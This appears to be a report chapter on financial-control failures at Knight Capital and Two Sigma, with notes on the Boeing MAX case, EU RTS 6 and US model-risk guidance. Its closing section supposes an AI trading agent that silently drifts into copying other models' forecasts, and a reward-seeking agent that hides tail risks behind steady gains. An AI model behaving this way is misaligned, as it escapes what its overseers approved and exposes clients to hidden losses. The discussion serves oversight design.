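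In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed. KUOW's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* gives the death toll as 346. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

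The criminal case took much longer. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but deferred prosecution under an agreement that required Boeing to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to the estimated saving from avoiding simulator training for pilots. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a fine equal to the saving is too small to deter unless detection is certain, although the compensation and the grounding cost Boeing far more.

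In 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025, so Boeing was never convicted. In 2022 a jury had acquitted the only Boeing pilot charged over the deception.

Boeing also lost some of its power to certify its own aircraft. The FAA lets a unit within the company issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA (2026) reports that it withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems.

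The FAA restored Boeing's power to issue certificates in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a sensible test because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own on similar aircraft. The two sets of findings were comparable over eight months, and Boeing regained the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The FAA continues to inspect and audit production.

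But this restriction did not address the main fault in MCAS. A factory inspection can show that an aircraft matches its approved design, but the dangerous version of MCAS was part of that design, so an inspector could have checked each of the two aircraft perfectly and still certified it. Closer review of the design is a better remedy. The FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and system safety assessments for the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version approved in August 2026.

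## Financial execution

A trading firm can protect itself from its own software by putting automatic limits between the software and the market. These limits work well against orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced, but do little when each order looks normal and only the reasoning behind it has changed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, has penalised two firms, one for each kind of failure. Neither case involved an AI agent, but in both, the software doing the trading was not what the firm thought it was running.

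### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of US stock trading. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's trading failure on 1 August 2012 to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere in the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight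 meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped automatically.

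In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

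Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

In one attempt at a repair, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so they started Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is usually a sensible first response to a bad update, and it would be for the medication agent, but it is safe only if somebody has checked that the earlier version can handle present conditions.

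### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange, even when a customer makes the trading decisions and uses the broker's connection. If an investment fund's AI agent traded through a broker, its orders would therefore have to pass the broker's controls.

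The rule requires controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit before those orders reach the market. The controls must also be designed to block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule.

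Knight had limits, but they could not stop an order. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

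The chief executive's certification of March 2012 was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar error, and all of them believed Knight complied with the rule.

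The real problem with Knight's certification was the reviews behind it. Better wording would not have saved the firm, because the chief executive would presumably have signed the correct sentence too. The reviewers mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, and did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed while the written description of the controls still omitted important systems, and knew that revisions were pending.

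Even a perfect certification would have been four months old when Knight installed the new code, and no one could have certified in March that July's code would work. An annual certification can cover software that changes during the year only if it certifies limits that hold whatever the software does. For example, a chief executive could honestly have certified in March that the router would stop at $2 million, provided somebody had tested the stop.

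The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A firm that investigates a drifting agent could easily do the same, correcting one faulty behaviour and leaving the agent's authority unchanged.

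Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* also lists a censure, an order not to repeat the violations and an independent consultant to review the firm's controls.

### Two Sigma's altered models

The investment adviser Two Sigma uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. Each model has parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns data into a forecast. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, staff could change the parameters of live models without approval. Employees recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not correct it until August 2023, after it found that a modeller had made unapproved changes to fourteen models.

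The changes caused some client accounts to earn about $165 million less than they otherwise would have, while others earned over $400 million more. Two Sigma repaid the accounts that had earned less, and two of its companies paid penalties of $45 million each.

The SEC brought a separate case against the modeller, Jian Wu, in September 2025. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that from November 2021 to August 2023 Wu told Two Sigma that the models were producing original forecasts, when he had changed them so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. This paid well because modellers earned bonuses for their models' contribution. Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) puts Wu's year-end pay for 2022 at about $23 million.

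Copying a good forecast may sound harmless, but it makes a firm more confident than it should be. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of four models, each with independent errors of the same variance, σ². The variance of the average is σ²/4. If one model starts copying another, the copied forecast gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each:

(½)²σ² + (¼)²σ² + (¼)²σ² = 0.375σ²

The variance has risen by half, from 0.25σ² to 0.375σ², although each model is as accurate as before, so testing the altered model alone would not reveal a problem.

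Profits would have been a poor alarm too. Across all the affected accounts, the changes appear to have made at least $235 million more than they lost, so anyone watching the total would have seen good news. (The gains do not excuse the losses, because an adviser owes a duty to each client.) Returns are also very noisy. Suppose a strategy's annual return normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a change lowers the average by 2 points. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing, the number of years needed is

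[(1.645 + 0.842) × 10 / 2]² ≈ 155

Comparing the models with one another is far quicker. If the correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.2 when the firm approved them and has risen to 0.5, the number of independent comparisons needed is

n = 3 + [(1.645 + 0.842) / (arctanh 0.5 − arctanh 0.2)]² ≈ 55

The function arctanh stretches the correlation scale so that the uncertainty is about the same at every value. With one independent comparison per trading day, the firm would have enough data in 11 weeks, and the alleged changes lasted 21 months. The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which the hospital's test of its medication agent does. A certification for a forecasting model should therefore limit its correlation with the firm's other models as well as its errors.

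The proceedings against Two Sigma ended with the settlement, but Wu's case is unresolved. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* lists criminal charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), and Caixin Global reports that Wu returned to China in 2023. US federal courts do not normally begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so the criminal case could wait indefinitely. The SEC could ask for a default judgment in its civil case, but it might have difficulty collecting the money.

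Caixin Global also reports that Wu admitted in August 2023 to making changes without approval, so a trial would probably concern why Wu made them. By the same account, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones after Two Sigma discovered the scheme. A firm that finds an unexplained change should therefore remove everyone's ability to edit the model and copy its current state before asking questions.

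### The duty behind each sanction

| Party | Conduct | Sanction or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | No automatic capital limits or adequate checks on outgoing orders; poor control of new code; inadequate reviews; defective certification | $12 million penalty, censure, independent consultant |
| Two Sigma | Left a known weakness uncorrected; lacked adequate written policies; failed to supervise the modeller | $90 million in penalties, censure |
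| Jian Wu | Allegedly deceived Two Sigma about the models and took inflated pay | SEC seeks repayment of gains, a penalty and an industry ban; separate criminal charges |

Knight's penalty also covered breaches of short-selling rules. Its router had sent sell orders without marking them as short sales, and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. An agent whose behaviour changes may likewise break rules that nobody considered when approving it.

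Two Sigma's $90 million in penalties covered a breach of a whistleblower protection rule as well as weak control of its models. The firm had required departing employees to declare that they had made no complaint to a government agency. The two failures are somewhat related, because a whistleblower might have reported the weak controls years earlier.

The $165 million was compensation, not a penalty. It did not depend on the case against Wu, so clients did not have to wait for a court to decide whether Wu had committed fraud. This arrangement would also suit AI agents, because clients can seldom tell whether an employee, a supplier or drift caused a loss.

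Knight's $12 million penalty was much smaller than Two Sigma's, but it came on top of the $460 million of its own money that Knight had already lost, and added less than 3% to that loss. The prospect of such a loss should deter a broker more than the fine does. At Two Sigma, the clients bore the losses until the firm repaid them. A firm that trades with other people's money has less reason to look for faults, so the authority has to provide more of the deterrence.

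The SEC reasonably decided, on these facts, not to make Knight's technician or its chief executive a party to its order. The technician made an ordinary mistake that a second person could have caught. The chief executive had more to explain, but the SEC found no intent to mislead.

### Testing, validation and kill switches in the EU

The European Union regulation known as RTS 6 (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that places its own orders would normally meet this definition.

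Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from the live market and get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits on such things as the number of instruments, order sizes and positions. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it.

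The firm must assess and validate its trading systems every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

While the market is open, the firm must monitor its algorithms and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and it must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages apply before an order leaves the firm.

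These duties closely match Knight's failures. A cautious introduction would have capped the eighth server's positions, and an alert within five seconds would have been much more useful than 97 unread emails. The kill function would have been of limited help, because it cancels orders but does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had stopped the router after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they grew at a steady rate. A firm therefore needs a plan for closing positions as well as a kill function, and should decide in advance who may use the function without asking permission.

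RTS 6 would have been less certain to catch the changes at Two Sigma. A review before each material change works only if the person making the change asks for one. The regulation also requires firms to restrict and monitor critical access to their systems, which is the duty most relevant to the weakness Two Sigma's staff had recognised in 2019. But it doesn't give a numerical test for when a change is material, so a firm could reasonably treat each altered parameter as minor, even as such changes accumulated across fourteen models.

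The American controls and the European limits are robust because they apply whatever caused the order. But both sets of rules leave a similar gap for AI agents, since the duties to test and review depend on somebody knowing that a change has happened.

### The US model-risk guidance of April 2026

Banks have a separate tradition of checking their models, starting with those that estimate credit and market risk. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

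The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. Afterwards, the bank should compare the model's output with what happened, and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that no longer performs as expected.

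Much of this guidance would suit an AI agent. It calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Under the guidance, banks should also monitor models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. They should consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, the risk that Two Sigma's copied forecasts created.

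But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover an agent that chooses trades with a large language model, though it does cover an older statistical model that forecasts the same prices. The definition also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so it probably wouldn't cover Knight's router. Neither Knight nor Two Sigma was a bank in any case, but a bank's trading desk could have the same problems.

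Despite the exclusion, these tools remain subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out and the Federal Reserve states in the same footnote. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against a violation of law, or against an unsafe or unsound practice that results from poor management of a model.

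*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to treat agentic AI. The objection is fair, because the guidance doesn't specify how much an agent may change before it needs validating again, or whether its supplier should announce updates. Suppose a bank's credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and an agent uses the estimate to decide whether to sell the loan. The guidance covers the estimate, but if the agent gradually gives it less weight, the credit model will pass every check while the bank's decisions get worse.

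The gap also makes sanctions harder to predict. A regulator could call the bank's control of its agent unsafe after a large loss, but the bank could reply that nobody had told it what safe control required. That reply would be weaker if the bank had written its own limits and then ignored them, so a careful bank may hesitate to write any. That would be a mistake, because without limits the bank could not show that it had been careful. It could record its limits in an Agent Reliability Profile of the kind Hsu and colleagues propose.

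In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced with the guidance that the agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about generative and agentic AI. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June that such a request imposes no new rules and helps the agencies gather views before deciding whether to act.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI of every kind. The framework covers banks' ordinary uses of AI, including payments, credit decisions and market activities, and is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. (The agency prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved the text.)

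The OCC (2026) bases an agent's risk less on its technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over, and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is better than the April definition of a model, and it would have ranked Knight's router among the riskiest systems.

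Examiners can ask what an agent is allowed to do, what happens if it fails, who monitors it and who is accountable for it. They can also look for evidence from testing, performance monitoring and independent audits that the controls still work. The framework says a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the consequences grow, which does not require stricter controls even for an agent that can trade.

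Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. A bank can therefore learn from the framework what examiners may ask about, but not which answers are acceptable. The framework guides only the OCC's own examiners, so a state-chartered bank supervised by another agency cannot assume that its examiners will ask the same questions. The OCC expects to revise the text regularly, so a bank should keep the version it used when approving an agent, in case somebody later judges the approval by a newer one.

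### Speed, intent, detection and remedy

Only automatic controls are useful against a fast failure. Knight had minutes to respond, and although senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, no automatic control stopped the orders, which continued for about 45 minutes. An automatic limit on each order does nothing against a slow failure like Two Sigma's, which the firm had almost two years to address. In that case, the firm needs someone to compare the models' present behaviour with their behaviour at approval.

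Intent affected the charges more than the harm did. Nobody at Knight wanted the trades, yet the SEC found that the firm had "willfully" violated the market access rule. Under American securities law, a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know it is breaking a rule. Knight met this standard by choosing to connect its router to the market with the controls it had. The fraud case against Wu depends much more on what Wu knew and intended.

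Both firms had information that could have prevented the loss. Knight's was in emails that nobody was assigned to read, so its failure was organisational. Two Sigma's employees had understood the weakness for more than four years, which is worse and helps to justify a larger penalty. If restricting access would have cost $2 million a year, or $8 million over four years, the deterrence formula given earlier implies that a $90 million penalty would deter a firm that thought its chance of being caught was above about 9%.

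The simplest remedies also differ. Knight needed a second technician and a limit connected to a shutoff switch. Two Sigma needed to stop modellers from changing live parameters without approval. It could also have deferred part of each bonus for several years, then paid it after checking that the model still did what its author had promised. Deferred pay would be especially useful against someone who may leave the country.

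### If no employee had made the change

Suppose an investment firm gives an AI agent permission to combine forecasts from several sources and place orders within set limits. The agent records which choices came before good results, and it can read the forecasts of the firm's other models. After some months it relies mostly on the other models' forecasts because they were often right. Clients would face the same risk as at Two Sigma, even though nobody had edited a parameter or lied about a model.

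The remedies from both cases would fail here. A second technician would have no deployment to check. Stricter access controls would not stop an agent from using information it is allowed to read, and the access log would show no violations. The firm would have to notice the rising correlation, then run the agent twice on the same past data, once with its old notes and once with its current ones.

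The agent's profits should not determine whether the firm considers the change acceptable. In Akhtyamov's simulated credit business, visible results could improve while hidden errors grew. A trading agent rewarded for steady gains could similarly learn to take risks that cause rare but very large losses.

Several legal duties would not change. The market access rule applies to the broker's controls, whether a technician, a modeller or an agent caused a mistaken order. RTS 6 would still require limits, monitoring and a kill function. An American adviser would still need adequate written policies and owe its clients care and loyalty. If clients lost money because the firm had not monitored the agent, the case for repaying them would be as strong as it was at Two Sigma.

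Charges that depend on a person's conduct would be harder to bring. An adviser's duty to supervise applies to persons who break the law, and an agent is not a person. Fraud generally requires someone to have deceived others or at least been careless with the truth, and the agent's developer may have believed every report. If the developer's bonus rose because the agent copied other models, but there was no misconduct, the firm could probably recover the money only under the employment contract. Firms should add a term allowing this before they deploy the agent.

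This would change if someone noticed the drift and kept quiet. A developer who saw the correlation rise but kept describing the forecasts as original would be doing much the same as Wu is alleged to have done. Managers who received a report and left the agent running would resemble Two Sigma's managers after March 2019. Investigators should therefore look for the first person who knew about the change, even if they cannot find anyone who caused it.

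The firm could reduce an agent's limits automatically as soon as the correlation alarm goes off, as the software in the simulated trading tests did when the market changed. It should normally let the agent close positions but not open new ones, since a complete stop could leave clients holding investments that nobody is managing. A person would then have to decide how quickly to sell, because a rushed sale can lose more money than the original fault.

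A supplier's update could also affect many firms at once. If 50 funds built agents on the same foundation model and a new version was slightly more likely to sell when prices fell, each fund's orders could stay within its limits while the combined selling pushed prices down further. No single fund or broker would see the pattern, and a market regulator could see it only if firms recorded which model version was behind each order. RTS 6 already requires firms to identify the algorithm responsible, so requiring the underlying model's version as well would be a modest extension.
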